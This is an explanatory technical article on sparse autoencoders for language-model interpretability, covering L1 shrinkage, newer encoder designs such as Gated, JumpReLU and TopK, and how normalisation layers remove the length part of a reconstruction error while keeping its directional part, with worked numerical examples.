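# How normalisation layers hide or enlarge the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders

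## Sparse autoencoders, spliced reconstructions and normalisation layers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. People who study how language models compute their answers use SAEs because the dictionary entries are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. The reconstruction always contains some error. Researchers can test how much this error matters by replacing the original state with the SAE's output and measuring how much worse the language model's predictions become. The size of the error doesn't reliably predict the size of this decline. Part of the reason is the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the state before almost every step of a modern model's computation.

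### The residual stream

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two sublayers, an attention layer that moves information between positions and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each position separately.

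A sublayer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last block, a matrix converts the stream into one score (a logit) per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The stream holds $d$ numbers per token, where $d$ is 512 in a very small model and can reach the tens of thousands in a large one. An activation is any vector the model computes along the way, and $x$ is the activation under study.

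The original transformer of 2017 normalised the stream itself, after each addition:

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x)).$$

Later designs moved the normalisation onto the path into the sublayer:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)).$$

This second arrangement is the pre-norm block. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed why it trains more easily. In the older arrangement, the gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so engineers have to begin with a tiny learning rate and raise it slowly. Pre-norm models can skip this slow start. According to *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), the pre-norm block has since become the default, in GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA among others.

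In a pre-norm block, the attention layer receives a normalised copy of the stream, and the block adds the layer's output to the original, unnormalised stream. The MLP then receives a normalised copy of the new total, and the block adds its output to the unnormalised total. Another normalisation sits between the last block and the logits. Every attention layer, MLP and logit therefore depends on the stream only through a normalised copy, but the stream itself is never rescaled, and its values can become very large. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter pre-norm model through training and found that the variance of the stream grew exponentially with depth. Some recent open models, such as Gemma 2, limit this growth by also normalising each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. They still normalise the sublayer's input, which matters most here.

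### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two normalisation functions are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one to speed up training. LayerNorm takes the $d$ numbers of a single vector, subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2.$$

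Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Ba and colleagues' formula has no $\epsilon$, a small constant that practical versions add to keep the division numerically stable when $\sigma$ is close to zero. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives $10^{-6}$ as a typical value.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the division did the useful work and the subtraction did not. They dropped the mean and divided by the root mean square of the entries. With $\|x\|$ for the length (Euclidean norm) of the vector, and leaving out $\epsilon$,

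$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}} = g \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

Their models performed about as well as before and ran 7% to 64% faster. The right-hand form shows that RMSNorm rescales every vector to length $\sqrt{d}$ without changing its direction, and then applies the gain. LayerNorm has the same form after the mean is subtracted. *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) writes it as $\sqrt{d}$ times the centred vector divided by its length. When the entries of $x$ already average zero, the two functions are identical except for the LayerNorm bias.

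The vector (9, 3, 3, 1) shows what happens to length when every gain is 1, every bias is 0 and $\epsilon$ is ignored. Its mean is 4, and the deviations from the mean are 5, −1, −1 and −3. Their squares average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. The squares of the original entries average 25, so the root mean square is 5. Doubling the vector doubles the standard deviation to 6 and the root mean square to 10, so the normalised output is unchanged in both cases.

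| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | LayerNorm output | Root mean square | RMSNorm output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 3, 3, 1) | 4 | 3 | (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1) | 5 | (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2) |
| (18, 6, 6, 2) | 8 | 6 | (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1) | 10 | (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2) |

The outputs are the same because doubling the vector also doubles the divisor. Any positive factor cancels in this way, as Ba and colleagues proved for LayerNorm and Zhang and Sennrich for RMSNorm. Restoring $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ makes the outputs slightly different. The first LayerNorm entries of the two rows then differ by less than $10^{-7}$.

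Interpretability researchers have often left normalisation out of their analyses. Elhage and colleagues did so, arguing that the neighbouring weights can absorb it, up to a variable scale factor. This is reasonable when studying a fixed set of weights, but the layer computes the scale factor, $1/\sigma$ (or $1/\mathrm{RMS}$), from each input vector. If an experimenter replaces that vector with an approximation, the scale factor changes too.

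### Sparse autoencoders

The approximations in question come from a particular idea about how models store information. A network may represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and relying on only a few being present at any moment. If so, a single entry of $x$ will mix many concepts, while a sum of a few well-chosen directions could separate them:

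$$x \approx b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, each $f_i(x) \ge 0$ gives the strength with which that feature is active, and $M$ is much larger than $d$. An SAE learns the directions and the strengths together. In the form that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, made standard, it has two steps. The encoder multiplies the centred activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The decoder adds up the directions, weighted by the surviving numbers:

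$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

The vector $f(x)$ is the sparse code, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Training minimises, over a large collection of activations,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths times a coefficient $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to exactly zero. The directions have length one because training could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave $\hat{x}$ unchanged. The penalty also causes shrinkage, meaning that the SAE systematically underestimates the strengths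 of the active features.

Sparse autoencoders vary in size and design. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the transpose of the encoder matrix as the decoder. Many later SAEs drop the L1 penalty and keep only the largest feature activations. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained one such SAE on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. It has 65,536 features, of which about 80 are active per token. It explained some 77% of the variance of the activations, so even a large recent dictionary can leave nearly a quarter of the variance unexplained.

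The loss measures the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ in the space that contains $x$, and it does not depend on anything the model does afterwards.

Researchers train SAEs at three main sites in a transformer: the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) covers all three in the open models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, taking the attention output just before the attention layer's final matrix. An SAE on an MLP or attention output approximates one addend of the residual stream and leaves the others exact, while an SAE on the residual stream approximates the whole sum. Naihin and Stambler point out that a residual-stream SAE also receives $x$ at full length, whereas the sublayers right after it receive a normalised copy. The SAE's loss therefore penalises errors of length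 that the next normalisation layer removes.

### Splicing, and two ways to read the damage

To test a reconstruction, an experimenter runs the language model up to the SAE's site, replaces the activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and runs the remaining layers with the model's weights unchanged. The substituted $\hat{x}$ is called a spliced reconstruction. If a residual-stream SAE is spliced in at every position, the later layers receive only the reconstruction.

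One measure of the damage is the rise in cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained to minimise. At each position, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. The experimenter averages the loss over a body of text, with and without the splice, and takes the difference.

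Even a small increase in loss from a splice can matter in practice. Kim and colleagues trained pre-norm models with 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, and these reached losses of 3.43 and 3.29 respectively. By this rough comparison, a splice that adds 0.14 to the loss cancels the benefit of nearly quadrupling the model's size.

Papers often report the rise as loss recovered instead. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, following Bricken and colleagues, compare it with the rise that comes from replacing the activation with zeros:

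$$\text{loss recovered} = 1-\frac{\text{loss with splice}-\text{normal loss}}{\text{loss with zeros}-\text{normal loss}} .$$

Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, replacing the activation with zeros raises it to 8.0, and splicing in the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.25. The SAE then scores 95%, which sounds close to perfect, even though the rise of 0.25 is well above the gap between those two models. Zeroing an activation usually does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

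The other reading is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole predicted distribution before and after the splice. If $P$ holds the original probabilities of the next token and $Q$ holds the probabilities after splicing, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy at a given position depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it can miss changes to the other probabilities. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, the original model might give probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while the spliced model gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token came next, the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42 because the other two probabilities have swapped. The loss can even fall if the splice happens to raise the probability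 of the right token. An interpretability tool needs to be faithful to the original model, whether or not that model was right, and KL divergence measures this faithfulness.

### Equal distance, unequal damage

The reconstructions (7.2, 2.4, 2.4, 0.8) and (9, 3, 3, 3) both lie at distance 2 from the earlier vector (9, 3, 3, 1), so the SAE's reconstruction term is 4 for each. The first is the original shortened by a fifth, and RMSNorm maps both it and the original to (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2). The second gets only the last entry wrong, and RMSNorm maps it to (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58), in which the last entry is almost three times what it should be. A sublayer that reads the normalised vector therefore gives the same output for the first reconstruction as for the original, but it may respond quite differently to the second.

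In real models, too, the size of an error is only loosely related to its effect on the loss, and the effect varies much more. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random errors to MLP outputs and found only a weak correlation between the length of an error and the change in loss. The effect of an error varied by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. SAE errors are not random, and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an early comparison in which spliced SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random errors of the same size did. Two reconstructions can therefore be equally far from the original and change the loss by very different amounts.

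## How an L1 penalty shortens a reconstruction and turns it

The L1 penalty grows in proportion to the total strength of the active features, so an SAE trained with it can lower its loss by underestimating those strengths, which makes the reconstruction too short. Weak features lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones, so the reconstruction also points in a slightly wrong direction. The next normalisation layer largely removes the error in length, but not the error in direction.

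### The penalty subtracts a constant

Suppose an activation contains a single feature with true strength $g$, so that $x = g\,d$, and suppose the SAE has already learned the right direction $d$. It only has to choose a strength $a \ge 0$. The squared distance to the original is $(a-g)^2$ and the penalty is $\lambda a$, so the loss is

$$L(a) = (a-g)^2 + \lambda a .$$

The derivative, $2(a-g)+\lambda$, is zero at $a = g-\lambda/2$. If $g$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, this value would be negative, and the best permitted choice is zero. The optimal strength is therefore

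$$a = \max\!\left(g-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right).$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$. A perfect reconstruction has no squared error but a penalty of 1. Halving the strength gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, a total of 0.75, so minimising the loss leads to an inaccurate reconstruction even though a perfect one is available. A ReLU encoder can follow the rule exactly, with a bias of $-\lambda/2$.

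The feature's frequency makes no difference in this derivation. When the feature is absent, a strength of zero adds nothing to the loss, so making the feature rarer scales the whole loss down without moving its minimum.

### Uneven shrinkage turns the vector

If several features are active and their directions are orthogonal, the squared error splits into one term per feature, and the penalty lowers each feature's strength by the same $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, true strengths of (10, 2) become (9, 1). The vector's length falls by 11%, from 10.2 to 9.1. The vector also turns by about 5 degrees, because the strong feature loses a tenth of its strength while the weak one loses half.

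Rescaling can't repair this. The best common factor for (9, 1) is 1.12, which gives (10.1, 1.12). The length is now almost right, but the second feature still has little more than half its correct strength. The squared error falls from 2 to 0.78, and the turn causes all of the remaining error.

| True strengths | Optimal strengths at $\lambda = 2$ | Length lost | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | (9, 9) | 10% | 0° |
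| (10, 2) | (9, 1) | 11% | 5.0° |
| (10, 1) | (9, 0) | 10% | 5.7° |
| (4, 2) | (3, 1) | 29% | 8.1° |

For any number of orthogonal features, all stronger than $\lambda/2$, the turn depends only on the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of their strengths:

$$\text{turn} = \arctan\frac{s}{m-\lambda/2} - \arctan\frac{s}{m}.$$

For (10, 2), the mean $m$ is 6 and the spread $s$ is 4, which again gives a turn of 5 degrees. With fifty active features of the same mean and spread, the vector would turn by the same angle. The turn disappears only when all the active features are equally strong.

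The directions in a real dictionary overlap, which changes how much the penalty subtracts from each feature. If two active directions have cosine similarity $\rho$, each feature loses $\lambda/(2(1+\rho))$ instead of $\lambda/2$. With dozens of active features, each overlapping differently with the others, the amount subtracted varies by feature and by token.

### An early measurement on Pythia-70m

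Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) states that shrinkage was at least partly why the company's SAEs recovered less of the loss than its interpretability team had hoped. It also cites an experiment by Wright and Sharkey (2024), who called the effect feature suppression.

Wright and Sharkey trained an L1-penalised SAE with 2,048 features on the residual stream at each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open model whose activations have 512 dimensions. The reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the originals' length in the first five layers and 99.5% in the last.

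They then tried to repair the trained SAEs by giving each feature its own multiplier between the encoder and decoder, and training the multipliers without the L1 penalty. They had to keep the encoder frozen because training it too made many more features active. They measured the squared error and the perplexity gap, which is the rise in perplexity caused by splicing in the reconstruction. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss.

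| What the fine-tuning could change | Squared error removed | Perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (more of the original training) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| One multiplier per feature | 6% | 16% |
| Multipliers, decoder directions and decoder bias | 9% | 24% |

Both repairs improved the model's predictions proportionally more than they reduced the squared error. Length alone can't be credited for this, because separate multipliers change the proportions between features and so also correct the direction. In the last layer, fine-tuning the decoder raised the average length of the reconstructions only from 99.5% to 100.1% of the correct length, yet the perplexity with the splice fell from 73 to 61, the second-largest fall among the six layers. Most of this gain probably came from direction, although the average could hide some reconstructions that were too long and others that were too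 short.

Wright and Sharkey also checked the derivation on the fifth layer's SAE. If the penalty subtracts a constant, weak features should need larger multipliers, while the absolute increase in strength should be about the same for all features. The multiplier fell with log strength (correlation −0.71), and the absolute increase was almost uncorrelated with it (−0.08). The derivation also predicts that frequency should not matter, but common features needed larger multipliers than rare ones (correlation 0.79). With frequency held fixed, the absolute increase depended on strength (partial correlation 0.38). The one-feature formula therefore predicts the main tendency but misses something about real dictionaries.

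Even the better repair left about three-quarters of the perplexity gap. Either shrinkage was a minor part of the problem, or the penalty had done damage during training that the repair couldn't undo.

### Why a short reconstruction need not be a shrunken one

A ratio of lengths below 1 looks like direct evidence of shrinkage. But an SAE with no shrinkage at all would produce one too, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure something else, the relative reconstruction bias:

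$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{x}/\gamma' - x\big\|^2 .$$

The average runs over a large set of activations, and $1/\gamma$ is the single factor by which all the reconstructions should be multiplied to minimise the squared error. Writing $s$ for $1/\gamma'$ and expanding the square gives

$$s^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2 - 2s\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x] + \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 ,$$

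which is smallest at $s = \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]\,/\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2$. Hence

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]} .$$

A $\gamma$ below 1 means that longer reconstructions would fit better. For the single reconstruction (9, 1) of the input (10, 2), $\gamma$ is 82/92, or 0.89.

Now take an SAE whose reconstructions already have the best possible scale, so that $\gamma = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x] = \mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2$. Putting this into the expansion with $s = 1$ gives

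$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 .$$

When no rescaling could improve an SAE's reconstructions, their mean squared length equals that of the inputs minus the mean squared error. The reconstructions are therefore shorter than the inputs on average unless the SAE is perfect. For a single input $x$, if the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ points in a slightly wrong direction, the closest point to $x$ along that direction is the foot of the perpendicular from $x$, which is nearer to the origin than $x$ is.

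This ordinary shortening can be large. If the squared error is 20% of the inputs' mean squared length, an unbiased SAE has a length ratio of $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89, in root-mean-square terms. Wright and Sharkey found the same ratio in their first layer. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which concerns SAEs trained on text from a single domain, derives $\gamma$ in the same way but describes it a little loosely as the extent to which the decoder underestimates the norm of its input. An SAE with $\gamma = 1$ still underestimates that norm whenever it makes any error.

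Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning helps to separate shrinkage from ordinary error as causes of the missing length. In the first five layers, tuning the decoder raised the length ratios to between 0.92 and 0.98 without changing which features were active. This recovered between 45% and 80% of the missing length, depending on the layer, while the squared error fell. So shrinkage caused a good part of the shortfall, and ordinary error may account for the rest.

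In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained an SAE without an L1 penalty on the third layer of Pythia-70m, keeping the 128 strongest features for each token. It explained 90.4% of the variance, and its reconstructions had 95.4% of the inputs' magnitude. The square root of 0.904 is 0.951, so ordinary error is enough to explain the missing magnitude. The match is only approximate because they measured magnitude by the sum of absolute entries, not Euclidean length. In the same experiments, SAEs with a plain L1 penalty lost up to about 25% of the magnitude, at around 22 active features.

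Shrinkage, as measured by $\gamma$, varies a good deal with the setting. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that it gets worse as $\lambda$ rises and fewer features stay active. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which tested SAEs on models that play board games, $\gamma$ was about 0.98 for chess and about 0.80 for Othello. Because $\gamma$ is a single factor for a whole dataset, it can equal 1 even when some features are too strong and others too weak, and it doesn't measure the resulting errors in direction.

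### Selecting features without taxing their strength

An encoder determines which features are active and how strong they are. Sparsity requires limiting how many features are active, but the L1 penalty also weakens the ones that remain. The remedies for shrinkage all try to set the strength of active features using the reconstruction error alone.

Anthropic first tried a different penalty, $(A/B)\tanh(Ba)$ for a feature of strength $a$. It rises with slope $A$ near zero, like an L1 penalty, and then flattens out, so weakening a strongly active feature barely reduces the penalty. These SAEs recovered more of the loss for a given number of active features, often by a wide margin. But many more of their features were active very often, some on over 10% of inputs, and the team found the features much harder to interpret. It tried to correct this, failed, and put the idea aside.

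Rajamanoharan and colleagues split the encoder instead. Their Gated SAE computes

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\mathrm{gate}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{mag}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{mag}}\big).$$

The first factor is a gate, equal to 1 or 0, that switches each feature on or off, and the second sets the feature's strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the quantity inside the brackets, so it can close a gate without weakening the features whose gates are open.

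The on–off step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the reconstruction error alone couldn't train the gate. The loss therefore includes an additional term, the error in reconstructing $x$ from the gate's own values through a frozen copy of the decoder. The copy is frozen so that the penalised gate values don't affect the feature directions, and performance dropped when Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze it. The resulting SAEs had a $\gamma$ of about 1. At comparable fidelity, they needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs.

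To save parameters, the gate and the strength path share their directions and differ only in scale and bias. The encoder is then equivalent to a single linear layer followed by the JumpReLU function, which keeps a value unchanged above a threshold $\theta$ and sets it to zero below:

$$J_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An ordinary ReLU can suppress weak values only by subtracting something from all of them. With a bias of −1, it turns inputs of 10 and 2 into 9 and 1, whereas a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 leaves them at 10 and 2. But even with a JumpReLU, training will shrink the outputs if the loss contains an L1 penalty on them, a criticism that Rajamanoharan and colleagues make of an early JumpReLU design. To avoid this, the penalty has to depend on how many features are active, not on how strong they are. Training the threshold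 also requires an approximate gradient, because the function jumps there.

TopK is the simplest of these designs. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the rest. The loss is only $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, so training doesn't reward smaller activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI developed this approach in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), using GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4, had 16 million features. In their comparison, Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs all reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs at a given level of sparsity, and TopK was the best overall.

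Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by running a trained SAE, keeping its decoder and set of active features fixed, and searching for the feature strengths that minimised the squared error. The search raised the strengths of ReLU SAEs on average, as shrinkage predicts, but not those of TopK SAEs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that packs 32 synthetic features into 8 dimensions. With about four features active, the search raised strengths by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and lowered them by 0.05% in the TopK SAE. It still removed 65% of the TopK SAE's squared error, against 91% for the L1 SAE, so the TopK strengths were also inaccurate, though not consistently too high or too low.

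### How much of the improvement comes from fixing shrinkage

Gao and colleagues also spliced their reconstructions into the language models. Compared with earlier SAEs, TopK improved the models' loss more than it improved the squared error. With 128 active features in GPT-2 small, a TopK SAE gave a lower loss than a ReLU SAE with the same squared error.

At equal squared error, the ReLU SAE did more damage to the predictions than the TopK SAE. If shrinkage affected only length, the ReLU SAE should have done less damage, because more of its error would be in length, which hardly affects the predictions. Most of the harm must have come from something other than the error in length, and the uneven shrinkage derived above is a candidate.

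It is only one possible explanation, since the comparison changes several things at once. A TopK SAE selects different features, uses exactly $k$ of them for every token, and learns different directions. The inputs were also unusual, because Gao and colleagues subtracted each activation's own mean and scaled the result to length one before passing it to the SAE. The SAE therefore never had to reconstruct the original activation's length.

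Experiments that hold the directions fixed suggest that shrinkage explains the smaller part of the L1 penalty's harm. When Gao and colleagues corrected the strengths of their ReLU SAEs, both the squared error and the language model's loss improved, but this closed only part of the gap to TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained ReLU SAE for a one-layer model and learned a new scale and offset for each feature's strength. This removed the shrinkage but delivered only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. They attribute the rest to worse encoder and decoder directions, which the SAE learns under the L1 penalty and which correcting the strengths cannot repair. This would also explain why so much of the perplexity gap survived Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning. If so, the penalty distorts a reconstruction's direction both by getting the proportions between features wrong and by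 making the SAE learn worse features.

### Shrinkage in SAEs of 2025 and 2026

Chaudhry and colleagues describe JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK as the state of the art in efficiency. Shrinkage in the strict sense should matter little for these SAEs, so any damage their reconstructions do needs another explanation.

L1 training is still in use. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses a ReLU encoder and a penalty on the mean absolute activation. The penalty's bias matters more when the activation strengths are themselves the measurement. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a feature's share of the total activation in an L1-trained SAE to measure the share of the network's capacity that the feature takes up. In the earlier example, the penalty reduces the weak feature's share from its true value of 2 out of 12 (17%) to 1 out of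 10 (10%). Even if the penalised strengths are the best allocation under a limited budget, as the paper argues, the shares depend on $\lambda$ as well as on the network.

A TopK SAE can represent the direction in which activations vary most either with one well-aligned feature or with several partly aligned ones whose other components cancel. Both reconstruct it perfectly, so the training loss doesn't favour either, and two training runs may settle on different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds an L1 penalty back to TopK, which favours the single feature because the partly aligned ones need more total strength. On GPT-2, this made the features from different runs more alike. By the derivation above, the penalty should also shrink the selected features again, by an amount proportional to its coefficient.

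Chaudhry and colleagues vary the L1 penalty by feature, giving a low weight to features that are often strongly active and a high weight to the rest. They add a small penalty on squared strengths to stabilise training. In theory, this eliminates shrinkage for the genuine features under idealised assumptions. With about 128 active features on Pythia-70m, their SAE explained 85.4% of the variance and kept 87.6% of the magnitude. Ordinary error alone would leave roughly 92% of the magnitude, the square root of 0.854, so some shrinkage probably remains.

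## What normalisation removes from an error, keeps and enlarges

Even an SAE with no shrinkage makes reconstructions that are somewhat too short and point in a slightly wrong direction. Geometry determines exactly how much of this error survives a single normalisation layer. The formulas for the layers come from published work. The numerical examples, the comparison of SAE errors with random ones, and the three cases at the end where normalisation enlarges the error are calculations from those formulas, not measurements on any model.

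Suppose a residual-stream SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ goes straight into a normalisation layer. We start with RMSNorm, with every gain equal to 1 and no $\epsilon$. This excludes SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, because the model adds their reconstructions to the rest of the stream before normalising.

### Splitting an error into length and direction

The length error is the difference between $\|\hat{x}\|$ and $\|x\|$. The directional error is the angle $t$ between the two vectors. By the law of cosines, the squared distance between them is

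$$\|\hat{x}-x\|^2 = \|\hat{x}\|^2+\|x\|^2-2\,\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|\cos t .$$

Subtracting and adding $2\|x\|\|\hat{x}\|$ splits this into two parts:

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|^2 = \big(\|\hat{x}\|-\|x\|\big)^2 + 2\,\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|\,(1-\cos t).$$

The first part is zero when the lengths agree, and the second is zero when the directions agree.

*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes RMSNorm without gain as a radial projection onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. The post-normalisation error $E$ is the distance between the original and the reconstruction after both have passed through the layer. It is therefore the straight-line distance between two points on that sphere:

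$$E = \left\|\sqrt d\,\frac{\hat{x}}{\|\hat{x}\|}-\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right\| = \sqrt{2d\,(1-\cos t)} = 2\sqrt d\,\sin\frac{t}{2}.$$

Neither length appears in the result. Lei (2026) arrives at the same chord formula in *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block*, while explaining why models tolerate very coarse rounding of their weights.

Substituting $E$ into the split and rearranging shows what the layer does to a given squared error:

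$$\frac{E^2}{d} = \frac{\|\hat{x}-x\|^2-\big(\|\hat{x}\|-\|x\|\big)^2}{\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|}.$$

The layer removes the squared difference in length between an activation and its reconstruction, and divides the rest of the squared error, the directional part, by both lengths. The reconstruction's length therefore still matters, so if two reconstructions of the same activation have equal directional parts, the shorter one has turned further from the activation's direction.

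Some SAE studies already measure $E$ or an equivalent quantity. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) applies LayerNorm to activations before comparing them in later layers. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports the cosine distance of each reconstruction, $1-\cos t$, which equals $E^2/(2d)$.

### An error of length 3 on an activation of length 10

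Suppose $x$ has length 10 and the reconstruction lies at distance 3 from it. Only the direction of the error changes between rows of this table, so the squared error is always 9, or 9% of the squared length of $x$.

| Direction of the error | Length of $\hat{x}$ | Squared length error | Directional part | Turn | $E^2/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight back along $x$ (pure shrinkage) | 7.00 | 9.00 | 0 | 0° | 0 |
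| 45° from straight back | 8.16 | 3.39 | 5.61 | 15.1° | 0.069 |
| Orthogonal to $\hat{x}$ | 9.54 | 0.21 | 8.79 | 17.5° | 0.092 |
| Orthogonal to $x$ | 10.44 | 0.19 | 8.81 | 16.7° | 0.084 |
| 45° from straight ahead | 12.31 | 5.32 | 3.68 | 9.9° | 0.030 |

In the first row, $\hat{x}$ is $0.7x$, and the layer removes the whole error. The second and last rows have the same sideways component, 2.12, but the shortened vector turns 1.5 times as far as the lengthened one, because the same sideways step turns a shorter vector through a larger angle.

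A random error is close to the error in the fourth row. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction has on average $1/d$ of its squared length along any given vector. Lei obtains the same fraction for perturbations spread equally in all directions. For Qwen3-8B, where $d$ is 4,096, a random error of length 3 typically has a component of about 0.05 along $x$. The rest is orthogonal to $x$, so $\tan t = 3/10$ and $x$ turns 16.7 degrees.

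An optimally scaled SAE is close to the case in the third row. When $\gamma = 1$, the average of $\hat{x}\cdot x$ equals the average of $\|\hat{x}\|^2$, so the error is orthogonal to the reconstruction on average. If it is also orthogonal for a particular token, then $0$, $\hat{x}$ and $x$ form a right triangle with $x$ as the hypotenuse. So $\sin t = 3/10$ and the vector turns 17.5 degrees, which is the most an error of length 3 can turn it. The points at distance 3 from $x$ form a sphere, and the line from the origin that touches this sphere at the largest angle to $x$ is a tangent, which is perpendicular to the radius where they meet.

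After normalisation, the squared error is therefore about 9% larger for the optimally scaled SAE error than for the random one. In both cases the directional part is roughly 98% of the original squared error. The difference comes almost entirely from the divisor, because the SAE's reconstruction has length 9.54 and the randomly perturbed vector has length 10.44.

If the damage to the model's predictions grew in proportion to $E^2$, SAE errors of this size would do about 9% more damage than random ones. The difference would rise to 21% when the squared error is a fifth of the squared length of $x$. SAE errors would do twice as much damage as random ones only when the squared error is about 73% of the squared length, and less than 3.5 times as much for any error shorter than $x$. At the error levels of a usable SAE, the geometry of one normalisation layer can't produce a two- to fourfold gap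 between SAE errors and random errors of the same size. A gap that large must have another cause, such as later layers responding more strongly to some directions than to others.

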